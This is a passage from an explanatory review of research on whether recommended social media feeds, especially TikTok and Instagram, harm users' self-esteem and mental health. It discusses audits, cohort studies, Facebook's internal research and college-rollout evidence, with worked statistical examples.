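Productivity posts offer morning routines, study schedules, ways to break habits and plans for getting rich. They overlap with the other kinds of posts. Movember's status videos praise wealth and self-reliance. *Normalizing toxicity*, a study of recommender algorithms and young people's mental health, gives one of its model users an interest in both neurodiversity and inspirational success stories. The pairing makes sense because a person who can't concentrate may look for both a better timetable and a diagnosis.

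Movember's researchers sorted such videos by their message and did not check whether the advice works. Even sound advice can harm self-esteem if a video promises that anyone with enough discipline can succeed. A viewer who then fails at a diet, for example, may blame their own lack of discipline instead of the diet. The risk is greater for a depressed person who struggles to get out of bed, because they will fail often.

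Paula Saukko, who studies how people with eating disorders use social media, found a similar pressure in earlier interviews. Loughborough University's *How to feel safe while using social media rather than quitting outright* contrasts "digital cocooning", in which participants felt safe, with "entrepreneurial networking", which fuelled pressure and exclusion. Saukko says people who stepped back from competition could feel better but also struggled, because the world around them still expected them to compete.

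### Mental health advice and self-diagnosis

A self-diagnosis video typically lists signs of a condition and invites viewers to recognise themselves. Such a video can mislead even if everything it says is true. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 viewers have the condition, and 90% of them recognise the sign in themselves, along with 40% of everyone else. Then 27 viewers with the condition and 388 without it recognise the sign. Only about 6.5% of the viewers who recognise it have the condition, even though the video was right that most people with the condition show the sign.

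A recommended feed can make the mistake harder to notice. If a viewer watches the first video closely, the system will recommend more like it. These later videos add very little evidence, because the system selected them based on the viewer having watched the first, but each one feels like further confirmation.

The audit by Jamie and colleagues is the most detailed recent study of what TikTok shows people interested in mental health. They created 30 new accounts with US internet addresses and ran them for seven days in January 2026, collecting 8,727 videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched with phrases expressing depression and loneliness, and the other half searched for help or advice. Each account watched 14 of the search results and then scrolled through about 40 recommended videos a day.

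A language model classified each video as it appeared as being about mental health or not. Ten accounts watched mental health videos for about 32 seconds and skipped the others after seven. Ten did the opposite, and ten watched every video for six to eight seconds. No account liked a video or followed anyone. The table shows what share of the videos the accounts saw were about mental health.

| Behaviour after the search | Searches expressing distress | Searches for help |
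|---|---|---|
| Lingered on mental health videos | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Watched everything briefly | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| Skipped mental health videos | 12.6% | 10.9% |

All the accounts had similar shares on the first day. On the second, the share dropped sharply for accounts that didn't linger, and it stayed low. For accounts that lingered, it climbed for several days and then levelled off.

Accounts that asked for help received almost the same amount of mental health content as those that expressed distress, but the mix was different. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had asked for help saw more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, which made up about 18% of everything they saw. For those that had expressed distress, potentially harmful videos outnumbered supportive ones and made up about 27% of everything they saw. People who want help will naturally watch videos that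 seem to offer it, and in this audit doing so led to potentially harmful recommendations as well as supportive ones.

"Potentially harmful" is a broad label here. The most common types were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning relentless cheerfulness that dismisses real illness or discourages people from getting professional help. Videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common. The label also covered misinformation about causes and treatments.

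One person checked 100 of the videos by hand and found that the language model had caught every mental health video, but that only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. If that rate held throughout, the true share was closer to 28% for accounts that lingered and 7–13% for the rest. The groups would still differ, but their feeds probably contained less mental health content than the headline figure suggests.

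The figures on harm are less reliable. The model did worse at identifying harmful videos, scoring about 65 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed videos and false alarms. The paper gives a second harmful share for the accounts that lingered, about 42–43% of the For You page regardless of how they had searched. The two sets of figures can't both be right, because the searches supplied only a small part of the videos. The lower set is more believable, because if 43% of the page had been harmful and 45% about mental health, there would have been almost no room for the supportive videos that the accounts also received.

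Jamie and colleagues argue that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, because even the accounts that skipped mental health videos kept getting some all week. This is plausible, but all 30 accounts had searched, so we can't tell how many such videos a new user would get without searching, especially since the model wrongly labels some other videos as mental health videos.

### Recovery posts

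People recovering from an eating disorder often look for others who have recovered. Griffiths and colleagues also examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery tags for *Blurring the Boundaries*, the 2026 study whose viewing histories appeared earlier. They took the top 25 results for each of ten tags in June 2025, without logging in.

Posts could fall under several themes. About 58% contained material in line with recovery, such as a creator arguing against their own guilt about eating. Half contained material that could reinforce the illness, including romantic portrayals of it and comparisons of bodies or meals, and about 28% sent mixed signals. The first two shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of the posts contained both kinds of material. The 50% figure is rough because one researcher led the coding and the method is meant to interpret themes, not count them. But an earlier study cited by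 Griffiths and colleagues found diet culture in 44% of 241 recovery posts.

Recovery posts and posts promoting eating disorders appeared in the same feeds. Over a month, the 42 patients received an average of 139 recovery videos and 39 that promoted eating disorders. Patients who received more of one kind tended to receive more of the other, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the patients ranked in the same order on both counts). The correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for how many videos each patient received overall. About a quarter of the videos they identified had both kinds of tag.

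Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the recommender may link the two kinds because both hold the attention of people with eating disorders. The correlation fits that idea, but it would also appear if some patients searched for both. The study did not look at which kind came first. It found no link between how much recovery content patients saw and how severe their symptoms were, although the sample was small.

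Some users do describe watching or liking an eating disorder recovery video and then receiving videos that made things worse. Parnell and colleagues named one of their themes "From Helpful to Unhelpful" after these accounts. Participants found it helpful to see people with eating disorders lead full lives outside the illness. The posts they found unhelpful were food diaries, before-and-after pictures of weight gain, and gym content from accounts that were supposedly about recovery.

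Even good recovery content could do harm. One woman compared herself with people who were recovering faster and concluded she wasn't working hard enough, while part of her wanted to stay ill. Others knew about the "Not Interested" button but said they could use it only when they were in a healthy state of mind. One said she would open the account behind an upsetting video and then perhaps press the button, which would give the recommender contradictory signals.

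These interviews show how the feed felt to a particular group. Parnell and colleagues spoke to 30 people and analysed the 17 who discussed TikTok's effects on them. All 17 were women, and most had experience of anorexia. People unaffected by TikTok would have had little reason to mention it.

Participants in Saukko's 2026 study of 31 UK adults described both harm and help from social media. Some felt "bombarded" with advertisements for dieting and fitness after engaging with material about eating disorders, Loughborough University reports. Many also used the platforms to find practical recovery advice and messages of self-compassion, and some saved posts to look at in difficult moments. They blocked or unfollowed accounts and reported advertisements to keep their feeds bearable.

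Some participants felt that what they saw had contributed to setbacks in their recovery. Saukko's *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content* describes these as self-reported experiences, not causal findings. The interviews may also be several years old. In 2022, Saukko's *Mental Health and the Libertarian Structures of Social Media Platforms* presented 31 interviews with people with eating disorders. If these are the same interviews, they describe feeds with fewer recommended posts than today's.

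### What people gain

Jamie and colleagues cite *"I See Me Here"* by Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2023), an early study of mental health content on TikTok, for the point that feeds can both support and harm people. Its title describes recognition well: the relief of finding that somebody else has the same experience. Someone who believes their thoughts are uniquely shameful may get more from one frank video than from a leaflet.

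People who recognize their own experience in mental health content can go on to find a community. Parnell and colleagues review earlier research which found that people with eating disorders gained support and validation online, and that being online lowered barriers to seeking help. A recommender can be useful because people don't need to know what to search for. Someone who has never heard the name of their condition can still come across a video that describes it and linger on it.

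The most important benefit of this content is probably that it may lead people to treatment. Some of the recovery posts that Griffiths and colleagues studied explained that an eating disorder is a mental illness and that nobody can identify it by weight alone. Learning this could persuade someone who thinks they aren't thin enough to be ill that they should see a doctor. Supportive videos in the audit by Jamie and colleagues included professional advice, coping strategies supported by good evidence and details of crisis services. Because the audit used test accounts instead of real users, it could not show whether such videos lead people to treatment.

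In the example of the self-diagnosis video, 27 of the 415 people who recognised themselves had the condition. If all 415 see a professional, those 27 may get treatment they would otherwise have missed, and most of the others learn that they don't have the condition, though this causes some worry and uses up appointments. If none of them do, the 27 go untreated and the other 388 may wrongly believe they have the condition. The same accurate video could therefore help or harm, depending on what viewers do next and whether they can get an assessment.

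### How could harmless posts add up to harm?

A feed could lower self-esteem even if no single post would upset anyone. This might happen in at least four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The simplest way this content can lower self-esteem is by repeatedly reminding people of a shortfall. Someone might rate their friendships 8 out of 10, their work 7 and their looks 4. If they give each equal attention, their average is 6.3. If a content bubble about looks takes up 60% of their attention and leaves 20% for each of the others, the average weighted by attention falls to 5.4, even though their ratings haven't changed. Real self-esteem is not a weighted average, but the example shows how attention alone could lower it. A bubble about something the person rates highly would raise the average.

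In Kilby and Mickelson's experiment, which lasted a few minutes, body-acceptance videos kept people thinking about their looks, but more positively, so attention to a subject need not hurt. The experiment was too short to show whether weeks of such attention change a person's overall sense of worth.

The standard people compare themselves with can also rise as they improve. If a student raises their focused study from two hours a day to three while the people in their feed go from four hours to six, the student's shortfall grows from two hours to three even though they have improved. This can happen without any creator becoming more extreme, if the system replaces beginners' videos with those of more accomplished people as the student's interest deepens.

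A feed that selects for impressive people also sets a high standard from the start. If it shows only the top 1% on a trait that follows a bell curve, those people average about 2.7 standard deviations above the typical person. Someone who sees nobody else may come to regard that level as normal.

Interviews support the idea that people's standards shift with what they see in their feeds, but they do not test it. A participant in *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, a study of social media and eating disorders, said that the more people see unrealistic ideals, the more normal those ideals seem. Another described a competition over who could be thinnest and who could recover fastest. A proper test would track both the standards in people's feeds and their own standards over several months, and check whether the feeds change first.

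A feed that keeps presenting ordinary forgetfulness, restlessness or sadness as symptoms could also persuade healthy people that something is wrong with them. They might then notice every lapse and avoid things they could have managed. For someone who is ill, calling these experiences symptoms can replace self-blame with an explanation. The audit by Jamie and colleagues shows that self-diagnosis videos reach people who watch mental health content, but it involved no viewers, so it can't show whether anyone's view of themselves changed.

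Finally, many creators sell products or coaching to fix the shortcomings they describe. Three-quarters of the videos that Porteous and colleagues analysed promoted supplements or "superfoods". Of the 71 creators in *Unqualified Advice and Product Promotions*, 56% advertised health or fitness products and 38% promoted their own. The livestreamer Madsen describes sold a self-improvement course for $50 a month and reportedly earned over $100,000 a month in total. Madsen uses the term "diagnostic masculinity" for the way such influencers identify viewers' flaws and then sell coaching to fix them.

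A seller of this kind benefits if customers stay dissatisfied, even if the seller believes in the product. The experiment by Beos and colleagues comes closest to testing this. It included supplement videos and measured men's intentions to use muscle-building substances, but it did not follow the men to see whether they bought anything or how they felt afterwards.

### Telling a harmful bubble from a sustained interest

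The share of a feed that one theme takes up isn't enough to determine whether the theme does harm. Someone training for a marathon and someone who exercises compulsively might both get 40% fitness videos and watch them equally closely. They would differ away from the phone, in whether they can take a rest day without distress, still eat with friends, and get any satisfaction from reaching a goal.

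Researchers could combine donated viewing histories with short weekly questionnaires about self-esteem, mood, eating and daily life, then compare different weeks for the same person. If self-esteem tends to fall after weeks with more dieting videos, that suggests the videos are harmful. If the extra dieting videos come after the fall, the person may be turning to them because they already feel bad. Both could be true of the same person, in which case low self-esteem would lead to watching more dieting videos, which would lower it further.

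A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. A platform could recruit adult volunteers whose feeds are at least 30% videos on one theme, and cut that share to 10% for half of them over two months. Varied videos on neutral subjects would replace the removed ones. Researchers would then compare the two groups on self-esteem, symptoms and how often they sought out the theme.

| After the cut | People rarely look for the theme | People often look for the theme |
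|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem or symptoms improve | Harmful bubble that people don't miss | Harmful content that people still want |
| No improvement | Harmless habit | Sustained interest |

A trial estimates average differences between groups, so it would not show which of these categories each person belongs to. It would need enough participants to analyze each theme separately, as well as people who began with high symptoms, since results for looksmaxxing may be quite different from results for recovery advice. It should also record whether people contact a doctor or therapist. Cutting mental health videos could spare some users a false self-diagnosis but keep others from seeing a video that would have led them to get help, and the average self-esteem score might not change.

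## How closely is social media use linked to poorer mental health in adolescents and adults?

Adolescents who spend more time on social media tend to have slightly poorer mental health than those who spend less. The correlations in large studies are mostly between 0 and 0.25, and they shrink when researchers adjust for family background and earlier symptoms. Studies that follow the same young people for years have found mixed results on whether heavier use comes before worse symptoms. There is much less research on adults.

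These studies are relevant to lasting harm, the third link in the chain. But nearly all of them measure how many hours people spend on social media, so an hour of messaging friends counts the same as an hour of watching dieting videos. This means they can't separate the effect of a recommended feed from the effect of everything else people do on the apps.

### How measures and controls change the result

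The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known analysis in 2019. Orben explains in *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter on the same work, that researchers had drawn conflicting conclusions from the same surveys because they could choose which questions counted as well-being, which technology to study and which factors to control for. One British survey allowed about 604 million defensible combinations of these choices.

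The analysis used three surveys from 2007 to 2016, covering a total of 355,358 adolescents in the US and UK. For each survey, it tested thousands of combinations of measures and controls and reported the median result, a method called specification curve analysis. The table shows some results from the British survey. A value of −0.05 means that adolescents whose technology use was one standard deviation (SD) higher scored 0.05 SD lower on well-being, on average.

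| Analyses included | Median association with well-being |
|---|---|
| All 20,004 that were run | −0.032 |
| Hours on social media only | −0.056 |
| Hours of electronic games only | +0.013 |
| Well-being rated by the adolescent | −0.046 |
| Well-being rated by a caregiver | About 0 |
| No control variables | −0.068 |
| With control variables | −0.005 |

Across the three surveys, technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Orben concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify changing policy.

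The control variables make the largest difference, and whether to include them depends on whether they influence technology use or result from it. The controls included household income, the mother's psychological distress, closeness to parents and the adolescent's attitude to school. A mother's distress could plausibly lead to both heavier use and lower well-being, so leaving it out would exaggerate the role of technology. But if heavy use makes teenagers feel less close to their parents or dislike school, controlling for those things removes part of the real effect. The true figure could therefore lie between −0.068 and −0.005.

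The association also varies with how researchers measure use, though not always in the same direction. Orben later reported in *Discussion* that well-being correlated most negatively with technology use when people reported their use from memory. A newer meta-analysis found the reverse for one outcome, healthy social and emotional development, which was more strongly associated with use when devices recorded that use. All three surveys in the 2019 analysis predate the shift to recommended feeds.

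### Recent estimates for adolescents

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent meta-analysis, combined 153 studies that followed children and adolescents over time. Social media use had a correlation of 0.09 with depression and −0.14 with self-perception (how favourably young people see themselves). The second figure is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to −0.01. Both associations remained when the researchers included only the studies they rated as good.

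A correlation of 0.09 is small. If use and symptoms both follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 adolescents with above-average use have above-average symptoms, compared with 47 of every 100 with below-average use.

*The Impact of Social Media on Adolescents’ Eating and Sleeping Habits* found only two studies on eating with results it could combine. Their average correlation was 0.35, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.70, which is compatible with a strong association or none.

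### What is known about adults

Most reviews that include adults cover only young adults. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents*, which also covers young adults, combined 24 studies and found an average association of about 0.22. This is more than twice the figure for depression in Teague and colleagues' analysis, but the two aren't directly comparable, because this review counted risky kinds of social media use as well as time spent. Results also varied so much between studies that, judging by the reported spread, another similar study could easily find anything from −0.05 to 0.48.

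One survey of 2,601 women in Spain suggests that the association may weaken with age (cited in Pruccoli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2022, *The use of TikTok among children and adolescents with Eating Disorders*). Among those aged 14 to 24, more frequent Instagram use was linked to body dissatisfaction, low self-esteem and a stronger desire to be thin. Among those aged 25 to 35, it was linked only to the desire to be thin.

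Older adults also compare themselves with people on Instagram. *Research on Instagram and Teens Summaries from the Facebook Files*, the campaign group Fairplay's summary of internal company research, describes a survey in which 33% of all users and 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with others'. Comparison was worse among women of all ages. The survey did not measure whether people who compared themselves became ill.

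### Comparing people and following one person

Social media use and symptoms can be correlated across people even if no one's symptoms change when their own use does. The table gives invented figures for three teenagers' daily hours on social media and scores on a depression scale.

| Teenager | Ordinary month | Heavier month |
|---|---|---|
| Ella | 1 hour, 4 points | 2 hours, 4 points |
| Noor | 3 hours, 8 points | 4 hours, 8 points |
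| Tom | 5 hours, 12 points | 6 hours, 12 points |

Teenagers who use social media more have higher scores, and a survey in either month would find a perfect correlation. But no one scores higher in the month they use it more, so cutting Tom's use by an hour would probably not help him. Perhaps Tom is lonely, and loneliness raises both his use and his score.

A survey that compares teenagers with each other can also miss a link that exists within each of them. Each teenager's symptom score could rise by a point in months when they used social media more, but if their usual scores were unrelated to their usual hours, the survey might find almost no link.

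Researchers often separate the two patterns with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It estimates each person's usual levels of use and symptoms, then tests whether a year of heavier use than usual for that person tends to be followed by a year of worse symptoms than usual, and the reverse. This removes the influence of anything stable, such as personality or a long-standing family problem, but not of things that change, such as bullying that starts in the same year as the heavier use.

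### What the large cohorts found

Two large studies used this model and reached different conclusions. Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other over time*, followed 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, who were about twelve and a half at the first of three yearly surveys. In that survey, the correlation between hours on social media and symptoms of anxiety and low mood was 0.24 among girls and 0.10 among boys. Yet pupils who used social media more than was usual for them one year did not have more symptoms than usual the next. The estimates were close to zero for both sexes, and the result was the same when the researchers separated browsing from chatting and posting.

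The surveys were a year apart, so they may have missed some effects. Within a single survey, girls who were using social media more than usual also tended to have more symptoms than usual. This correlation was 0.20 in the first year and fell to 0.04 by the third. An effect that fades within weeks would produce such a link, but so would a falling-out with friends that made a girl both unhappy and more likely to use social media.

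*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,876 US children from the age of 9 or 10, with four yearly assessments. Children who used social media more than their peers on average did not have more depressive symptoms on average. But a rise in a child's own use was followed by a rise in symptoms a year later, with standardised effects of 0.07 between the second and third assessments and 0.09 between the third and fourth. There was no clear effect in the first year, when the children averaged only about seven minutes of use a day.

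The children in this study were younger than the Manchester pupils, and their caregivers reported the symptoms. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, as might the country or the years covered.

The two teams also use different standards for what counts as a meaningful effect. Both cite benchmarks that call 0.03 small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large for this kind of estimate, and Nagata and colleagues use them to describe their effects as medium. Cheng and colleagues add that effects below 0.10 are probably not meaningful, because unrelated things often correlate at about that level in large surveys. By that standard, the American effects would probably not be meaningful.

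Only one study of this type concerns TikTok and body image. According to a 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues, Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found that TikTok use did not predict later body image, or the reverse. The reviewers call the study highly underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effects being tested. Even a simple correlation would have to be about 0.18, twice the larger American effect, for a study of 229 people to have a good chance of detecting it. The null result is therefore weak evidence that TikTok has no effect on body image.

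Two other recent cohort studies compared heavier and lighter users while adjusting for their earlier mental health. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. It compared those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one, adjusting for earlier depression, anxiety, bullying, sleep, parental support and other factors. A year later, the share with high depressive symptoms was 6.3 percentage points higher among the heavier users (confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9), or roughly 28 in every 100 compared with 22. The researchers had to estimate at least one missing answer for four in five participants.

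Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, followed about 2,350 London pupils from age 11 or 12 for two years. Those who had used social networks for more than three hours a day had 1.7 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms at follow-up, and 1.6 times the odds for anxiety, compared with those who had used them for half an hour or less. Pupils whose use fell between these levels showed no clear increase in symptom severity. This suggests a threshold, but only 274 pupils in the depression analysis were in the heaviest group, and most of the 6,590 children who originally joined the study were not in the final analysis.

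### Does distress come first, or does something else cause both?

Commenting on Teague and colleagues' meta-analysis in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis on associations between digital media*, Orben says that children who are already struggling may turn to social media for comfort or distraction. Only about a fifth of the results in the combined studies took account of how the children were doing at the start.

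The Manchester and American cohorts showed little sign that symptoms lead to more hours on social media. However, distress could change what people watch without changing how long they watch, which a survey that asked only about hours would miss. Strickland and colleagues' study of students and restrictive eating videos supports this possibility, although Griffiths and colleagues caution that its analysis did not separate changes within a person from differences between people.

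Shared causes explain part of the association. In the London study, the heaviest users' odds of more severe depressive symptoms were 1.80 times those of the lightest users before adjustment. This ratio fell to 1.47 after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, parents' occupations and earlier emotional and peer problems, a reduction of about a third on the logarithmic scale that such models use. Factors that the study didn't measure could explain more of the association.

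Poor sleep may be one way that heavy use leads to symptoms. Shen and colleagues estimate that short sleep and taking a long time to fall asleep accounted for 11% to 33% of the associations. But they measured sleep and social media use at the same time, so some pupils may have been scrolling because they couldn't sleep.

Teague and colleagues found an association between social media use and depression of about 0.12 in studies that followed children for up to a year, but only 0.03 in those that followed them for more than three years. If heavy use did lasting damage that built up over time, the association should not weaken this much. But children's habits also change, and a light user at 11 may be a heavy user at 14, which would weaken the long-term association even if the harm were real.

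### Hours of use and compulsive use

Compulsive use, which researchers often call problematic use or social media addiction, means having trouble stopping even when the use interferes with sleep, school or friendships. Someone who spends an hour a day on an app can have this trouble, while someone who spends three hours may not.

Compulsive use may be more closely linked to poorer mental health than time spent on social media. Nagata and colleagues cite a Dutch study from 2016–2018 in which problematic use predicted poorer mental health a year later, but the frequency of viewing and messaging did not. This fits the earlier finding that TikTok users with eating disorders differed from other users in how hard they found it to stop, but not in how many hours they spent on the app.

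Questionnaires can exaggerate this association, though. Many ask whether people use social media to escape bad feelings, and depressed people are more likely to say yes because they have more bad feelings to escape. Their distress then raises their scores for both compulsive use and depression. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of students in *Correlations between social media addiction and anxiety, depression, FoMO, loneliness and self-esteem*, but correlations between questionnaires can't show whether the compulsive use or the distress came first.

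### Who shows stronger associations?

The association is often stronger in girls than in boys, as in the raw figures from Manchester. In London, the association between total use and the severity of depressive symptoms was stronger in girls, but most other associations were similar in both sexes. In Melbourne, heavier use was associated with 6.7 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 girls and 5.8 more per 100 boys. Because fewer boys had such symptoms to begin with, their relative increase was larger, at 49% compared with 22%. Heavier use was also associated with more anxiety among boys, but not among girls.

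The link also seems to vary with age. Teague and colleagues found a stronger association with depression at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11. In Melbourne, the estimated risks were greatest at 12 and 13. Among girls of that age, heavier use was associated with 10.8 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100, although the confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 18.9.

Young people with mental health conditions use social media differently from those without. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2017 survey of 3,340 people aged 11 to 19 in England. Clinical raters assessed whether participants had a condition, so the study does not rely on symptom cutoffs. Those with conditions reported spending more time on social media. Those with anxiety, depression, eating disorders and similar conditions also compared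 themselves with others more, and likes and comments affected their mood more. Those with behavioural conditions such as ADHD differed only in time spent. Because the survey took place once, it can't show whether the conditions or the differences in social media use came first.

During an Italian lockdown in early 2021, Pruccoli and colleagues surveyed 78 patients at an eating disorder centre, nearly all of them girls, with an average age of 14.5. Of these, 46 (59%) said that using TikTok made them feel "somewhat more insecure", and patients who spent longer on the app were more likely to report this. In the paper's summary, the researchers make the stronger claim that TikTok reduced these patients' self-esteem.

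Sixteen patients praised the recommender system for showing them videos that matched their interests and bringing similar people together, while 14 complained that it repeated the same trends until they affected people's thoughts and behaviour. The survey had no comparison group and recorded what patients believed had affected them. It is good evidence that many young patients experience TikTok as bad for their confidence, but it does not show how much their confidence would improve without it.

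### What Facebook's internal slides reported

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, September 2021) revealed research by Facebook, now Meta. One 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". A March 2020 presentation gave the figure as 32% and made clearer that it referred to Instagram's effect on girls when they felt bad about their bodies.

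The company later published the slides with its own comments, which explain who answered. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the survey went to Instagram users aged 13 to over 65 and worked in three steps:

1. Each user answered yes or no to six randomly chosen questions about difficult experiences in the past 30 days, on or off Instagram.
2. Anyone who said yes at least once got follow-up questions about one of those experiences.
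3. The follow-up asked whether Instagram had made the experience better, made it worse or had no impact.

Only girls who had already reported a body image problem were asked whether Instagram made it better or worse. Fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries answered. Raychoudhury (2021), writing for the company in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, reports that 22% of them said Instagram made things better and 45.5% said it had no impact. That leaves about a third, or fewer than 50 girls, who said it made things worse.

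The share of all girls who blame Instagram for making them feel worse about their bodies depends on how many feel bad about them to begin with. In the survey that Fairplay summarises, 32% of teenage girls felt bad about their appearance in general and 44% about their weight. If a third of such girls blame Instagram for making it worse, that is about 10% to 14% of all teenage girls on the app. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys, and the first was not representative. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points.

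Other slides came from a different project, which combined a survey of about 2,600 teenagers in the US and UK with focus groups and interviews. According to one slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". The slide was based on 40 teenagers whom Facebook had recruited because they were struggling. In its comments on the slides, the company said that the discussion guide asked directly how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

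Another slide reported that 6% of US teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 13% of those in the UK, traced the thoughts to Instagram. Facebook says this calculation left out everyone who had no problems and everyone who said that none of their problems had started on Instagram. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 16, or about 1%, said they had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. According to a third slide, quoted in Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*, one in five teenagers felt worse about themselves because of Instagram. Facebook commented that this figure applied only to the UK.

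Raychoudhury argues that the research shows that Instagram helps many teenagers. For 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than made it worse. Among girls who had felt lonely, 51% said better and 13% said worse. But these answers are also opinions about cause, so they can't show that Instagram helps, just as the body image answers can't show that it harms. Comparing the problems is more informative, because the girls answered the same kind of question about each one, and body image was the only problem that more girls said Instagram had made worse than better.

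### Do small averages matter?

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, along with the researcher Zach Rausch, think these associations point to serious harm. The psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski doubt that the evidence supports this. Both sides accept that the average correlation is small.

Haidt, Rausch and Twenge object to averages that mix girls with boys and social media with other technology. The figures above give this objection some support. In the British data, the association was nearly twice as strong for hours on social media as for technology use overall, and in Manchester the raw correlation for girls was more than double that for boys.

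They also argue that a small correlation can correspond to many cases of illness. Suppose that use and symptoms follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.09, and that 10% of adolescents score above a depression cutoff. About 11.6% of those whose use is one SD above average would then score above the cutoff, compared with 8.4% of those one SD below. The heavier users would be over a third more likely to have a high score, even though use explains less than 1% of the variation in symptoms. Among millions of adolescents, that difference could amount to many people.

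The sceptics reply that this calculation doesn't establish cause. Odgers has stressed that unhappy adolescents may simply use social media more. If so, none of the extra cases would disappear when they stopped. In the Science Media Centre's round-up, the psychologist Chris Ferguson suggests that effects this small may be only noise from imperfect methods. Very large surveys make this problem worse, because they can find statistically significant correlations below 0.01.

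The sceptics also argue that average effects are a poor guide to action if people respond differently. The Atlantic's *No One Knows Exactly What Social Media Is Doing to Teens* (2024) describes growing agreement among researchers that the effects depend heavily on the person, which makes it hard to know how to intervene. Restricting all teenagers' use might protect a vulnerable few but deprive others of a source of support. Przybylski has complained that outsiders "can't study the active ingredient" of Instagram because the company holds the data.

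The sceptics have the stronger case on whether social media causes poorer mental health, since the association shrinks with better controls and the two largest within-person studies disagree. But social media use can explain little of the variation in mental health across a population and still seriously affect a few people, so a small association is a poor reason to dismiss a possible harm. Orben has moved somewhat towards this view in public, saying in 2026 that the new meta-analysis did not prove that social media causes harm but did strengthen the case for protecting young people online.

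Haidt and Rausch also argue that social media can harm pupils who rarely use it, but none of these studies can test this. If most of a school's social life moves to Instagram, these pupils may feel left out, and classmates may still judge their looks by the standards they see there. Comparing heavy and light users in that school would understate the harm, because the light users would suffer some of it too. Comparing whole schools or regions before and after a platform arrives could reveal such an effect, as long as nothing else that affects mental health changed at the same time.

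## What happens when people join or leave social media?

US students' mental health got slightly worse when Facebook became available at their colleges, and in later trials, adults who left Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks felt slightly better on average. These results are better evidence of causation than correlations in surveys, because users' moods did not determine who had access. But they measure the effect of a whole platform rather than the recommended feed alone.

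### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other colleges in stages, and opened to the general public in September 2006. Until then, students could join only with an email address from a college that had access. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the dates when colleges got access to estimate Facebook's effect. They found these dates for 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

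Because Facebook reached colleges at different times, the colleges still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. One is needed because students' mental health might have been getting worse anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that depression rises from 24% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and from 20% to 22% at a college still waiting for it. Depression at the first college would probably have risen by two percentage points without Facebook, as it did at the second, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the other two points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two colleges need not start at the same level, but the method assumes that depression would have risen equally at both without Facebook.

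Facebook opened first at more selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health, so their mental health might also have been changing differently. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of this in the semesters before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had Facebook for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. Those with longer access tended to have worse mental health. Any other explanation would have to account for both findings.

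Facebook's arrival worsened an overall index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). By the researchers' estimate, this raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The figure covers all students, including the roughly 15% who did not join. Effects were strongest among students whose age, gender and other fixed characteristics predicted a higher risk of mental illness.

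Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among US college students between 2000 and 2019. They assume that the effect stayed the same as the platform changed and did not build up with longer use. Their own results suggest that it may build up, so the 24% is only a rough illustration.

### Comparison without a recommended feed

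Braghieri and colleagues think unfavourable social comparison is the most likely explanation. The effect was larger among students who might feel worse off than their peers, such as those who lived off campus or had credit card debt. The estimate for overweight students was in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant on its own.

After Facebook arrived, students also thought their peers drank more, although students' own reported drinking rose much less. Their guesses did not become more accurate, which suggests they took the parties they saw on Facebook as typical of college life. This evidence is indirect because the survey did not measure how often students compared themselves with others.

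*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that Facebook in 2004–06 had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Students used it to look up people they knew or wanted to know. Algorithmic ranking came later, so a recommender system cannot explain the 0.085 SD effect.

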